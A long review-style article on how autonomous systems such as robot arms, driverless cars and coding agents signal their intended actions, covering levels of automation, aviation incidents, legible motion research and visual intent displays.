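# Requiring autonomous systems to signal their intended actions before acting

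## Who is told, when, and what they can do about it

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out its actions without a person steering each one. Examples include robot arms, driverless cars and software agents (programs that work through a task on someone's behalf). Any of these can signal its next action by the way it moves, by a lamp or spoken message, or by stopping to ask. Some designers include such signals by choice, and some laws require them. The purpose is usually safety, since a person who knows what a machine is about to do may be able to get out of its way or stop it.

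A robot arm reaching across a table toward two cups can swing out to the left from the start, so the person sitting opposite sees that it is heading for the left-hand cup well before the gripper arrives. A driverless car approaching a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting can slow early and use a lamp on its front to show that it will yield. A coding agent, a program that writes and runs code, can stop before deleting a folder of files, show its user the command, and wait for the user to allow or refuse it.

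All three machines make announcements. An announcement is any signal that tells a person or machine, called the receiver, what an autonomous system is about to do. It need not use words, and the receiver need not be able to object to the action. The lamp is an announcement even though the pedestrian cannot forbid the car to drive on.

### What an announcement needs in order to prevent harm

An announcement does nothing by itself. It prevents harm only through what the receiver does next, and for that four conditions have to hold.

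The receiver has to understand the signal. A pedestrian who sees a new kind of lamp on a car may take it to mean "I will stop", "you should stop" or nothing at all. Trained people misread machines too. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The pilot wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the flight computer was in a different mode and treated the entry as 3,300 feet per minute, a much faster descent. The cockpit displays showed enough information to reveal the mistake, but the crew did not make the connection.

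The receiver also has to be paying attention. In 1994 an Airbus A330 crashed at Toulouse on a test flight in which the crew cut one engine to idle to simulate a failure. At the same moment the autopilot switched into a mode for levelling off at a set altitude, and the pilots missed the change. The autopilot kept raising the nose, eventually to 31.6 degrees, to hold a climb rate it had calculated with both engines running. The captain disconnected the autopilot too late to recover.

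People who receive a signal need enough time to notice it, understand it, decide and move, and the time they get varies a lot between settings. When an airliner's collision-avoidance system tells a pilot to climb or descend, the other aircraft is typically 15 to 35 seconds from its closest point, and the pilot should react within 5 seconds. A ground-proximity warning comes 20 to 30 seconds ahead. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds ahead, and the driver probably has far less training than the pilot. These systems warn of outside hazards rather than announce a machine's own next move, but people have to go through the same steps in response to either kind of signal.

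Finally, the action has to match what was announced. Suppose the coding agent's message describes the folder as temporary files, but the command also deletes the only copy of someone's work. Even a user who reads carefully and has plenty of time to decide then approves the wrong thing. A missed or late signal mostly leaves the receiver where no signal would have, but a false one can leave them worse off because they act on it, as when the pedestrian steps into the road expecting the vehicle to stop. A true signal does the same harm if the pedestrian misreads it as a promise to stop.

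Because all four conditions must hold together, modest weaknesses add up. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). This figure is only an illustration, because real failures are not independent. Someone in a hurry, for example, has less time and also pays less attention.

### Being informed, having a veto, giving approval

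Receivers differ in what they can do about a signalled action. Some are only informed, and the action goes ahead even if they object. Others get a veto window, a set period in which they can stop the action, which otherwise proceeds. Others must give prior approval before the action can go ahead.

Engineers usually place these powers on a ten-step scale of "levels of automation". The scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people on the surface could control unmanned vehicles and their mechanical arms at depth. Fully autonomous robots did not exist, and steering every movement by hand was slow and clumsy, so the practical question was how to divide the work between operator and computer. The scale runs from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides everything and ignores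 the human. The original table ran to three pages, and most later writers use a condensed wording that Sheridan published in 1992.

Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, reprints that wording and applies it to one small decision. A car is steering itself within its lane when its computer detects that the driver has stopped taking part, so it begins handing the steering back. The levels differ in the message the driver gets and in what happens if the driver does not react.

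| Level | Wording of the scale | Message to the driver | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | "suggests one" | "You seem to be bored." | The car keeps steering |
| 5 | "executes that suggestion if the human approves" | "Shall I let you drive yourself?" | The car keeps steering |
| 6 | "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" | "I will hand over control to you in a few seconds." | The driver has to steer |
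| 7 | "executes automatically, then necessarily informs humans" | "I have just handed over control to you." | The driver already has to steer |
| 8 | "informs him after execution only if he asks" | None | The driver has to steer and does not know it |

On the original scale, the human must approve an action in advance at level 5, has a limited time to veto it at level 6, and is told only afterwards at level 7. No level covers telling the human in advance without giving them a say. Inagaki and two colleagues added one in 1997, level 6.5, at which the computer "executes automatically upon telling the human what it is going to do". They intended it for emergencies, when the machine has to act at once but an unexplained action would startle the operator. In Inagaki's example, a cruise control that sounds an alert and applies the emergency brake at the same instant counts as level 6.5, although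 the driver learns of the braking only as it begins and has no time to respond.

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when nobody responds. At level 5 the system waits for approval, whereas at level 6 it acts unless someone objects. If a car proposes handing control to a driver who has dozed off, it keeps steering at level 5 but gives the driver the wheel at level 6. Which level is safer depends on whether acting or waiting is more dangerous when nobody responds. Here the handover is plainly more dangerous, so level 5 is safer. Level 5 is also safer for the coding agent, because leaving files on the disk for another hour harms nobody. A car about to hit a wall, however, should brake without waiting for permission.

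Aviation has its own terms for this divide. *Automation Management Strategies: Pilot Preferences and Operational Experiences* defines "management by consent" as an arrangement in which the automation cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees (level 5), and "management by exception" as one in which it can start actions on its own. The second term is looser because its definition sets no minimum time for the pilot to object, so it can cover a real veto window, notice alone (level 6.5), or an action that the pilot discovers and reverses afterwards.

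*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) draws the line for human authority between levels 5 and 6 of automation. Up to level 5 the person has the final say, and from level 6 on the machine may act without the person's approval. That seems formally right, but how much control a veto gives the person depends heavily on how long they have to use it. A week-long veto window works much like prior approval if the person reads their messages. A half-second window is effectively level 6.5, where the machine tells the person what it is going to do and then does it.

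One school of cockpit design, "human-centred automation", holds that people should always have the last word. Inagaki disputes this with the example of an engine failure during take-off. Below a critical speed the crew should brake, but above it they should continue into the air because too little runway remains to stop. They have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, judge the situation, decide and begin to act. Inagaki's probability model gives the decision to the pilot when the aircraft is well below the critical speed, but to the computer when it is very close to that speed and the pilot might hesitate. Asking the pilot for approval at that point would use up the time needed for the decision.

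The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) bases its advice on risk instead of time. In *Automation*, a chapter of its 2003 design standard, the agency advises that automation should only suggest an action (level 4) when uncertainty and risk are higher. The two positions conflict only when a decision is both risky and urgent, and the FAA makes an exception for that case. It says automation should not overrule the user "unless there is not enough time for the user to make a decision", and cites two works for the exception, including an earlier paper by Inagaki.

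The choice of power also changes which of the four conditions is hardest to meet. With prior approval, the machine waits, so time matters less than attention, and the danger is that a person clicks "allow" without reading. A veto window requires both attention and time. Any power is of little use if the receiver cannot work the controls. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300 landing at Nagoya accidentally set off the autopilot's go-around mode, which aborts a landing and climbs away. The pilot knew the mode was on but did not follow the procedure that cancels it. Pilot and autopilot pushed in opposite directions until the aircraft stalled and crashed.

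### Operators and bystanders

The ten levels describe one computer and one operator. That fit reasonably well for a submersible and the person controlling it from the surface, but it leaves out pedestrians.

Akamatsu, in *Human Factors Issues in Interactions Between Human and Automated Vehicle*, treats the exchange between an automated driving system and its driver as one problem and the exchange between the vehicle and other people in traffic as another. The separation makes sense because the two groups have so little in common. An operator has controls, has usually had some instruction, and has a reason to watch. A bystander may never have met the machine before and did not sign up to supervise it. Bystanders can move away but usually cannot stop the machine, so on the scale they sit at level 6.5 at best. (A pedestrian who walks out in front of a cautious car may well force it to brake,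 but that is a veto at the risk of one's life.)

Each group also needs a different amount of warning. An operator needs enough time to press a button, while a bystander needs enough time to clear the path, which may take someone on crutches several times as long as a teenager.

The same announcement can reach both an operator, who can veto the action, and a bystander, who can't. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that places coloured shapes into matching holes while a supervisor stands beside it. When the arm heads for the wrong hole, the supervisor takes hold of it and pushes it toward the right one. A visitor across the table would see the same movement but could only move out of the way. With software, the bystander may get no signal. If the coding agent's folder is shared, the prompt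 goes to the user who started the agent, but not to the colleagues whose files are in the folder.

### Signals in the action, status signals and explanations

When the arm swings left toward a cup, the first part of the movement is its only announcement. Roboticists call motion legible when an observer who does not know the goal can infer it early and correctly. They call it predictable when it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, typically a short and efficient path. The car's lamp and the agent's prompt, by contrast, are separate signals that the designer adds to the action. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, make a similar distinction between a system that behaves as people expect and one that communicates to change what they expect.

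A signal carried by the action is hard to separate from what the machine does, although a misleading first movement is possible. Because this kind of signal cannot come before the action starts, it gives notice only of the part still to come. That works for an arm that takes two seconds to cross a table, but it is useless for deleting files, which is over almost as soon as it begins and has no visible lead-up. A separate signal can come as soon as the system has a plan, but then something has to guarantee that the action matches the plan.

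People easily confuse announcements with status signals, which show what mode a system is in. A light that means "this car is driving itself" is a status signal, and it doesn't tell a pedestrian whether the car will stop. According to Inagaki, operators surprised by automation ask what it is doing now, why it did that, and what it will do next. A status signal answers the first question, an explanation answers the second, and an announcement answers the third. The FAA's chapter also lists a system's operating mode and its intent as separate things the user should know.

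A status signal, which shows only a machine's current state, can still help people predict its next action if they know the machine's rules. Suppose a car on cruise control is following the vehicle ahead, and a third car cuts in between them. If a display shows which vehicle the system is tracking, a driver who knows that the system brakes for whatever it tracks can work out whether it will brake for the third car. A driver who wrongly assumes that the system has detected the third car may wait for braking that never comes. Pedestrians usually don't know the system's rules, so they can learn only its current state from a status signal.

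Missing status information causes some accidents that seem to result from a lack of advance notice. In 1985, one engine of a Boeing 747 failed at 41,000 feet near San Francisco. The autopilot held the aircraft against the uneven thrust by lowering the left wing, but the crew had no explicit indication of how much it was correcting. When the captain disconnected it to fly by hand, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived to 9,500 feet before the captain regained control. The autopilot had no new action to announce, but the crew needed to know what it was already doing.

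Explanations and logs differ from announcements in that they mostly come after the action. The message "I have just handed over control to you" is clear and true, but it comes too late for a driver who was not ready. A good explanation may still prevent the next accident. Sreedharan and colleagues stress that explanations also depend on their audience. A doctor, for example, explains a diagnosis differently to a patient than to colleagues. A log of deleted files lets the user find out what went wrong, but the user can recover the files only if someone has kept a copy.

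## Robot motion that reveals its goal early

When two cups stand close together on a table, a robot arm's shortest paths to them begin almost identically. Taking the shortest path is efficient, but a person across the table may not be able to tell which cup the arm is reaching for until it is well on its way. If the arm swings out to one side, the movement is a little longer, but the person can identify the goal much sooner.

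*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) describes this trade-off mathematically. It models predictable motion on how people expect someone to move toward a known goal, and legible motion on how people infer a goal from movement alone.

Moving as people expect conflicts with revealing the goal early whenever the expected path to one goal looks like the expected path to another. A robot arm then has to depart from the expected path to show people where it is going. If the arm is reaching for one of two cups that stand far apart, the direct path already reveals the goal, so the arm doesn't need to depart from it.

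### From a path to a probability

The mathematics is based on the principle of rational action from psychology, which is that people expect others to reach their goals efficiently. Dragan and colleagues assign each path a number C, which is lower for more efficient paths. An observer who knows the goal expects each path with a probability proportional to exp(−C). The path with the lowest C is therefore the most predictable, and each increase of 1 in C makes a path about 2.7 times less likely.

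An observer who does not know the goal compares the candidates in the light of the path so far:

P(G | path so far) ∝ [exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(current point)) / exp(−V_G(start))] × P(G)

P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal G was before the robot moved, and V_G is the lowest possible cost of getting from a given point to G. The top of the fraction reflects the cost of following the path so far and then taking the lowest-cost route to G. The bottom reflects the cost of the lowest-cost route to G from the start. A goal therefore loses probability when the path so far would have been a wasteful way to reach it. A final scaling makes all the goals' probabilities add up to 1.

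Suppose the cost is path length. The arm starts at (0, 0) and is going to cup B at (1, 3), but the observer at first thinks cup A, at (−1, 3), is equally likely. Both cups are 3.16 units from the start, and the distance already travelled is the same whichever cup the observer considers, so only the remaining distances matter. A third of the way along the straight path, at (0.33, 1), the gripper is 2.11 units from B and 2.40 from A. The observer gives B a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.30)), or about 0.57, which is only slightly above the initial 0.5.

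If the arm instead goes to (1, 1) and then straight up to B, its path is 3.41 units long, about 8% longer than the direct one. At (1, 1) the gripper is 2.00 units from B and 2.83 from A, and the observer gives B a probability of about 0.70. Part of the gain comes from the gripper having travelled further by that point (1.41 units against 1.05). After 1.05 units on the detour, the probability is 0.64, still clearly higher than the 0.57 on the direct path.

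To compare whole movements, the theory uses a legibility score, which averages the probability of the true goal over the duration of the movement:

Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger for earlier moments because almost any movement reveals its goal by the end, when the information is no longer much use. A typical choice is T − t, where T is the total duration, so the weight falls to zero at the end of the movement. With this weight and a steady speed, the straight path in the example scores about 0.59 and the detour about 0.64.

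These numbers depend on the scale of the scene. If every distance were doubled, the observer would assign B a probability of 0.64 on the straight path and 0.84 on the detour. The goal is harder to infer in a small scene because the robot could still turn to the other cup without travelling much farther, so the path so far is weaker evidence of its goal.

### How far to exaggerate

Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, used the score to plan movements as well as to grade them. Their program starts with the most predictable path and shifts it again and again in the direction that raises the score. They found that with two goals it need never stop, because moving still further from the wrong goal always raises the score a little. The same thing happens in the example with the cups:

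| Route to B | Probability of B at that point | Extra path length |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, through (0.33, 1) | 0.57 | none |
| Through (1, 1) | 0.70 | 8% |
| Through (2, 1) | 0.80 | 41% |
| Through (3, 1) | 0.84 | 89% |

Each step to the right adds less clarity about the goal and more inefficiency than the one before. The formula also becomes less believable. Someone watching an arm swing far out over the edge of the table may well conclude that it is broken or reaching for something else. The observer model leaves out these possibilities because it assigns all the probability to the goals on its list.

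The remedy is to have the program look for the most legible path only among those whose cost C is at most β. Dragan and Srinivasa call this set of paths a trust region. The limit keeps the planner to movements for which its model of the observer is roughly right, but it doesn't correct the model. The size of the region has to be determined by experiments with people.

The researchers recruited 320 people online and kept the results of 297. Each person watched one slow, 28-second video of a dot moving toward one of two goals, and stopped it as soon as they felt confident which goal the dot was heading for. A wrong guess scored zero, and a correct guess scored more the earlier it came. The seven versions of the path ranged from fully predictable to β = 320. (The cost function here was based on squared speed, so these β values do not translate into the path lengths above.) Paths with β of 20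 or more all scored significantly better than the predictable path, and the average score peaked at β = 40.

The researchers expected the score to fall beyond that point, but it did not fall significantly. The individual answers suggested that the stop-the-video method recorded little about the middle of the movement, because people who saw the most exaggerated path either guessed almost at once or waited until the end. In a follow-up, 90 people therefore watched only the first half of a path, guessed the goal, and rated their confidence and how strongly they believed that the dot was heading for neither goal. Confidence and accuracy were higher at β = 40 than at either extreme. (The printed p-value for the difference in confidence between 40 and 320 is 0.45, which does not fit the test statistic beside it and is probably a misprint.) Belief in "neither goal" was much stronger at β = 320.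 The case for a cap is therefore based on people's doubts about what they were seeing, not on slower guesses.

### People who work beside the arm

Watching a dot on a screen is easy, because the person has nothing else to do and no reason to hurry. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people work beside a real two-armed robot to fill tea orders. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. On the first order, the candidate cups stood far apart. The third order was the main test, with the cups close together and further from the robot.

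Each participant worked with legible, predictable and "functional" motion, in varying order. Functional motion reaches the goal without hitting anything but can twist about on the way. It did badly, but the researchers had deliberately picked the least legible of several functional paths, so the comparison between legible and predictable motion is more informative.

With legible motion, people identified the right cup 33% sooner than with predictable motion (p = .01), and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. The time to finish the whole order fell by less, and the drop was not significant (p = .27). The videos showed some people guessing the cup early, starting work, and then looking back at the robot to make sure. People save less time from a signal when they feel they have to check it. Legible motion made no difference on the first order, when the cups were far apart, as the theory predicts.

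The study provides limited evidence about safety and speed. The researchers made every movement last equally long, so legible paths took no extra time, though they would at a fixed speed. People rated the robot as equally safe with legible and predictable motion, and most even worked comfortably beside the erratic functional motion, which the researchers thought might be misplaced trust in a laboratory setting. People's sense of safety is evidently a poor guide to how well they know what a robot will do.

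The participants also misjudged what they had seen. They tended to say that legible motion matched their expectations at least as well as the direct path did, and some described the direct path as inefficient or as heading for the wrong cup at first. In a separate online test, 16 people who did not have to guess the cup picked the direct path as the expected one about 70% of the time. People seem to call a movement natural when it has made their task easier, so asking users which motion looks natural will not reliably show which motion they would have predicted.

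### People who supervise or share control

Guessing the robot's goal early helped people in the tea task, but a 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that it may not help people supervising a robot. Participants stood beside a robot arm and pushed it toward the right hole when it was heading for the wrong one. Each of the 60 participants supervised 64 attempts. The robot's own plan would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half. Each half was divided into groups of 10 that saw legible, predictable or illegible motion. Illegible motion first headed toward goals that the robot was not going to visit.

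People intervened more readily when the robot was competent. They missed 11.3% of the necessary corrections with the poor robot but only 2.8% with the good one. They also interfered with 9.8% of the good robot's sound attempts, compared with 2.0% of the poor robot's. The researchers had expected the opposite of both results. They suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a clumsy one the benefit of the doubt.

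Legibility did not significantly affect how accurately people corrected the robot, and there was no evidence that it led them to step in earlier. With the good robot, the average correction came after 13.6 seconds when the motion was legible and 13.5 seconds when it was predictable. With the poor robot, the averages were 14.8 and 14.3 seconds.

With only 10 people per combination, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Two features of the design could also explain the result. First, with legible or predictable motion, people on average stepped in with only 4% to 16% of the planned path left. Any movement has largely revealed its goal by then, so an early signal had little chance to matter. Second, half of the robot's planned mistakes were near misses, in which it would have put the shape down on the bench close to the correct hole. Legible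 motion helps people tell one known goal from another, so exaggerating the movement toward the left-hand hole does little to show that the gripper will land slightly beside it.

The benefit looks much larger when the person is steering. In shared autonomy, which is meant mainly for people with impaired movement, the user pushes a joystick while the robot predicts which object they want and helps them reach it. The robot's motion therefore reveals its prediction of the user's goal rather than a goal of its own. If it assists along the shortest path and two objects lie in nearly the same direction, users cannot tell whether it has predicted correctly. They have to keep steering even when the robot could finish alone, and they notice a wrong prediction late.

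*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that helps a user move a robot in a way that shows which object it guesses the user wants. The program can't plan a complete path in advance because the user may push the stick somewhere else at any moment, so it considers a set of possible small moves at each step. For each move, it divides the probability that a person would make it if they wanted the guessed object by the probability that they would make it if they wanted the most easily confused alternative. The logarithm of this ratio is the move's legibility. The program picks the move with the highest sum of closeness to the guessed object and λ times legibility, where λ is a weight. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary assistance.

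In a simulation, 20 people steered a disc toward one of two targets that lay almost in line. Halfway through, the program paused and asked which target the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, people answered correctly in 54% of trials, which is about chance. With goal-revealing assistance, they were right in 96% of trials at λ = 5 and 99% at the stronger setting, λ = 10. The share of trials in which they felt that the robot had understood them rose from 38% with ordinary assistance to 96% at λ = 5 and 99% at λ = 10. Ratings of the collaboration rose from 4.3 to 7.0 out of 10 at λ = 5 but did not improve further at λ = 10, which some participants found too assertive.

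Another 15 people used a real robot arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible assistance reduced their joystick input by 27%, but it lengthened the task by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds, because the arm took less direct routes. That trade-off is probably worthwhile for someone who finds the joystick tiring.

Both experiments placed two targets in nearly the same direction, a layout in which legible motion can help most. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident about the wrong target, which is the case that matters most for safety. An exaggerated swing toward the wrong box should at least expose the error early. But the system also gives the robot more control as it becomes more confident and gets closer to its target, until the user's input counts for only 20% of the combined movement. A user who spots the mistake then has to correct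 it with that reduced control. If the user has let go of the stick, the arm takes over completely and continues toward the wrong box unless the user intervenes.

### Learning what observers expect

All these planners need a model of the person watching, and researchers have mostly written those models by hand. *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) proposes learning the model from data instead. A neural network estimates how strongly each point on a path suggests a given goal. The program adds up these values along the path for each goal and converts the totals into probabilities. The training data could come from a simple experiment in which people watch movements and guess the goal, while researchers record how often they choose each one. Because the network learns only how an observer judges movements, not how to move, a planner can use it with new arrangements of objects.

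In their tests, however, Wallkötter and colleagues generated random paths for a simulated arm and trained the network on scores from four existing hand-made formulas, including the one by Dragan and colleagues, rather than on human guesses. The network learned to imitate all four closely and needed fewer examples than a competing method, which suggests it is flexible enough to replace them. The tests don't show whether it would predict real people's guesses any better than the formulas do, because a network trained on a formula learns the formula's mistakes too.

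Other researchers train the planner itself. Diffusion models, best known for generating images, can also generate robot movements by starting from random noise and removing it step by step until a usable path remains. A 2024 system called Legibility Diffuser steers the path away from the wrong object during this process. It does this even when the scene isn't ambiguous, so the robot makes an unnecessary detour when the objects are far apart.

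Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, make the exaggeration conditional. Their program first checks whether another object lies inside an ellipse covering the way to the goal and its surroundings. If so, a small added network steers the diffusion model toward legible paths. If not, a different one steers it toward efficient paths. The researchers trained these two networks on the most legible fifth and the most efficient fifth of the demonstrations, and left the large underlying model unchanged. The results below are for a simulated arm reaching for one of two blocks, on scales where higher is better:

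| Planner | Distance kept from the wrong block, ambiguous scene | Efficiency, ambiguous scene | Efficiency, clear scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion model | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Conditional planner | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

The conditional planner keeps less distance from the wrong block than Legibility Diffuser but wastes far less movement, especially in clear scenes. This advantage is tentative because Legibility Diffuser's code was not available, so Jacquet Crétides and colleagues rebuilt it and chose settings to resemble its published behaviour. They also did not test human observers, and distance from the wrong block is only a stand-in for what a person would infer. On a real arm, generating a movement took about 5 seconds on average, which is a long wait for a person trying to work out what the robot will do.

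Even so, checking for ambiguity first seems right. The tea study found no benefit from legible motion when the cups were far apart, and exaggerating every movement makes a robot less efficient.

### Crowded tables

Most of the experiments so far offered two possible goals. If a third cup stood at (0, 3), midway between A and B in the worked example, and the arm moved straight toward it, the observer would give that cup a probability of only about 0.35 when the arm reached (0, 1). Swinging to either side would make the cup on that side look more likely. Dragan and Srinivasa show that the most legible path to a middle goal is the direct one, so the arm has no way to signal the middle cup both clearly and early.

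In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with real robots. Forty people watched an arm reach for an object, first among 5 evenly spaced objects and then among 20 crowded ones. The arm paused between sections of its movement, and at each pause people ranked their guesses about its target. Half the movements came from an established legible planner and half from a new one, in which virtual forces pull the gripper toward its target and push it away from everything else.

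With both planners, people's guesses were further from the true target on the crowded table than on the sparse one (p < .0001). The two planners did about equally well on the sparse table, but the new planner did better on the crowded one. Its advantage was clearest in the first section of the movement, although people still had trouble guessing the target at that stage. A planner's success with five objects was therefore a poor guide to how it would do with twenty.

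Some of the decline was inevitable, because people are more likely to guess wrong among 20 objects than among 5. The tables also differed in the number of objects and their spacing, so the study cannot separate the two effects. The distinction may not matter much for a robot in a kitchen or workshop, since these places have many objects and little order. A lamp beside the target or a path projected onto the table may reveal the robot's goal there when the arm's movement cannot.

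Legible motion can create a more direct hazard by bringing the robot closer to obstacles. When Dragan and Srinivasa ran their program in a scene with an obstacle, it moved the path much closer to the obstacle than people would expect, because passing there distinguished the two goals better. A planner can include in the cost C people's expectation that a robot will keep well clear of things it could hit. But in a shared workspace the obstacle could be someone's hand, so a safe planner would need a fixed minimum distance that no gain in legibility can override.

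### Several people, several angles

The worked example assumes the observer is looking straight down on the table. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, point out that earlier planners were in effect designed for an all-seeing observer, whereas a real person has a single viewpoint that distorts what they see. Someone sitting at the side of the table, at eye level and in line with cups A and B, sees one cup behind the other. The swing to the right is then toward or away from that person, which makes it hard to judge, so a path made 8% longer for clarity may barely help them tell which cup is the goal.

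Nikolaidis and colleagues account for the observer's viewpoint by projecting the path and the goals onto a plane that matches the observer's view, and calculating legibility there. The robot can then choose a movement whose goal is easier to tell from where the person sits, and allow for objects that block the view.

*Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) applies a related idea to a wheeled robot that brings orders to restaurant tables. Its planner predicts the path that people would expect the robot to take to each customer, then rewards movement in the direction of the expected path to the intended customer and penalises movement that resembles the others. The planner ignores any stretch of the route outside the customer's field of view, assumed to be 120 degrees wide, and encourages the robot to stay inside it. If the customer turns their head, the planned route changes.

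A route designed to make a robot's goal clear to one person can make it less clear to others. Amirian and colleagues report that, in earlier work, such personalised routes helped the intended observer guess the goal more accurately but may have made other people's guesses less accurate. In a restaurant, a route designed for the customer waiting for soup may be harder to read for a waiter carrying plates behind the robot, who needs the warning more. Some planners look for a single movement that suits everyone watching, but people on opposite sides of a robot can need opposite exaggerations, and any compromise then gives both a weaker signal.

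### Wrong guesses about what people expect

Every version of the theory depends on the cost C, because an observer can learn from a detour only if they know what the normal path is. For a dot on a screen, a straight line at steady speed is a reasonable guess. An arm with seven joints also has an elbow and a wrist, and Dragan and Srinivasa admit that they do not know how people expect those to move. Their method gave sensible-looking results on such an arm, but they warn against assuming that it would on other robots, particularly those that look less human. Their earlier studies also found that observers have different ideas of what efficient motion is.

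When the assumption is wrong, a planner can send a signal that nobody receives. It may avoid a path that people would have found perfectly clear, or exaggerate in a way that they read as a fault. (The same model of the observer, used the other way round, can produce deliberately misleading motion.)

Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that the robot could learn each user's expectations from movements the user demonstrates, though this becomes difficult for arms with many joints. Alternatively, the user could get used to the robot until they expect its habits. Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues recommend studying trained and untrained observers separately, because a trained colleague may only need the robot to approach each object the same way every time. That would suit a factory, where the same few people work beside the same arm for months, but not a restaurant, where a customer who meets the robot once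 has to understand it on the first try.

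## Lights, displays and projected paths on robots and driverless cars

When a robot's movement cannot show where it is going, as when an arm reaches toward a crowded table, the robot can flash a lamp, play a spoken message, project an arrow on the floor, or show its planned path in someone's headset.

In *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (2023), Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on robots and counted 172 signals. About 54% of the signals announced a movement, 23% gave the robot's status, 16% asked someone to do something, such as open a door, and 8% only drew attention to the robot. Only 23 of the signals were intended for bystanders, and robots moved freely outdoors in only two of the papers. Most of this research is therefore about people who already have some reason to watch the robot.

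### Lamps, words and arrows on the floor

An arrow projected on the floor points directly at a place, whereas people have to work out which place a lamp, a beep or a sentence refers to. Pascher and colleagues suggest that this extra step makes such signals less intuitive. Lamps can also convey only a few meanings, as *Mirror Skin* (2025) points out. A lamp can easily show that a robot will turn left, but showing where it will touch someone's arm would take a complicated code. Projection is more precise, but bright light can wash it out, and people or furniture can block the beam.

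In one experiment that Pascher and colleagues describe, a robotic forklift projected its route onto the floor. People chose safer walking paths and could come closer without triggering the forklift's safety stop. *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021) describes two other comparisons. In one, projecting a robot's immediate and later path worked better than flashing lights. In the other, people made fewer errors with a projection than with a text description or a monitor. However, *Projecting Robot Navigation Paths* (2021) notes that one of the first projection studies ran no statistical tests.

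Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared several signals on a single robot in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*. They showed 210 people videos of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, waiting at a crosswalk, turning, passing a pedestrian or starting to move. Each person watched ten clips of about 10 seconds and predicted what the robot would do next, choosing from five actions or "other". With no signal, people chose correctly about 14% of the time. Body movements such as leaning and bowing raised this to about 44%, lights to 58%, speech to 82% and written words to 88%.

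The experiment probably overstates the advantage of words. The robot's text and speech used phrases such as "turning left", which nearly matched one of the answer choices, "turn left". The researchers also enlarged the display in the videos, and the viewers had nothing else to do. Words would have much less of an advantage on a noisy pavement or with someone who doesn't read the language.

People were also poor judges of how much they had understood. On a 7-point scale, they rated their confidence at about 4.7 when the robot gave no signal and 4.2 when it used body movements, although the body movements made them three times as accurate. As in the tea study, asking people for their impressions can't replace testing what they can predict.

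Adding a second signal with the same meaning did not make people more accurate than speech or text alone, perhaps because there was little room to improve. A second signal did help in another experiment in Pascher and colleagues' review, where a humanoid robot and a person picked objects from the same bins. A display on the robot showed the number of the bin it would go to next, and combining the number with a revealing movement worked better than either alone.

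A robot can use words to describe its plan or to tell a person what to do. *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with Busy Customers* (2025) describes a study of robots in narrow hallways in which newcomers strongly preferred instructions such as "Please continue moving forwards" to statements such as "I will move out of the way". Experienced users preferred the statements because they were less intrusive. According to the same paper, earlier studies of this kind assumed the robot would have a person's full attention, which a busy customer may not give it.

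### Previews through a headset

A robot arm can hit something with its elbow even when its gripper takes a safe path, and a lamp or a sentence can't easily convey that risk. In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) drew the whole planned movement as a trail of blue virtual arms. A person wearing a Microsoft HoloLens headset could see the trail in the real workspace before the robot moved.

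The researchers asked 32 people to judge whether each of 14 robot arm movements would hit blocks on a table. Everyone did this with the headset, with a similar picture on a monitor, and with no preview. In the last case, they watched the real arm and pressed a stop button if it seemed about to hit something. They were right 76% of the time with the headset, 66% with the monitor and 60% with no preview, though the difference between the monitor and no preview was not statistically significant (p = .065). Each judgement took about 12 seconds with the headset and 19 with the monitor. Many participants found it cumbersome to look around the virtual scene with a mouse, whereas headset wearers could walk around the table.

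Accuracy alone can mislead, because someone who stops every movement also stops every collision. Rosen and colleagues therefore calculated d′, a measure of how well people tell the two cases apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of colliding movements a person correctly identifies, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones they wrongly call collisions. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so someone who only guesses has a d′ of zero. The average d′ was 1.79 with the headset, 0.94 with the monitor and 0.82 with no preview. If a person made both kinds of mistake equally often, a d′ of 1.79 would mean stopping about 81% of colliding movements and 19% of harmless ones. At 0.94, the figures would be 68% and 32%. The headset is clearly better, but a supervisor using it would still miss about one collision in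 five, so they shouldn't be the only safeguard.

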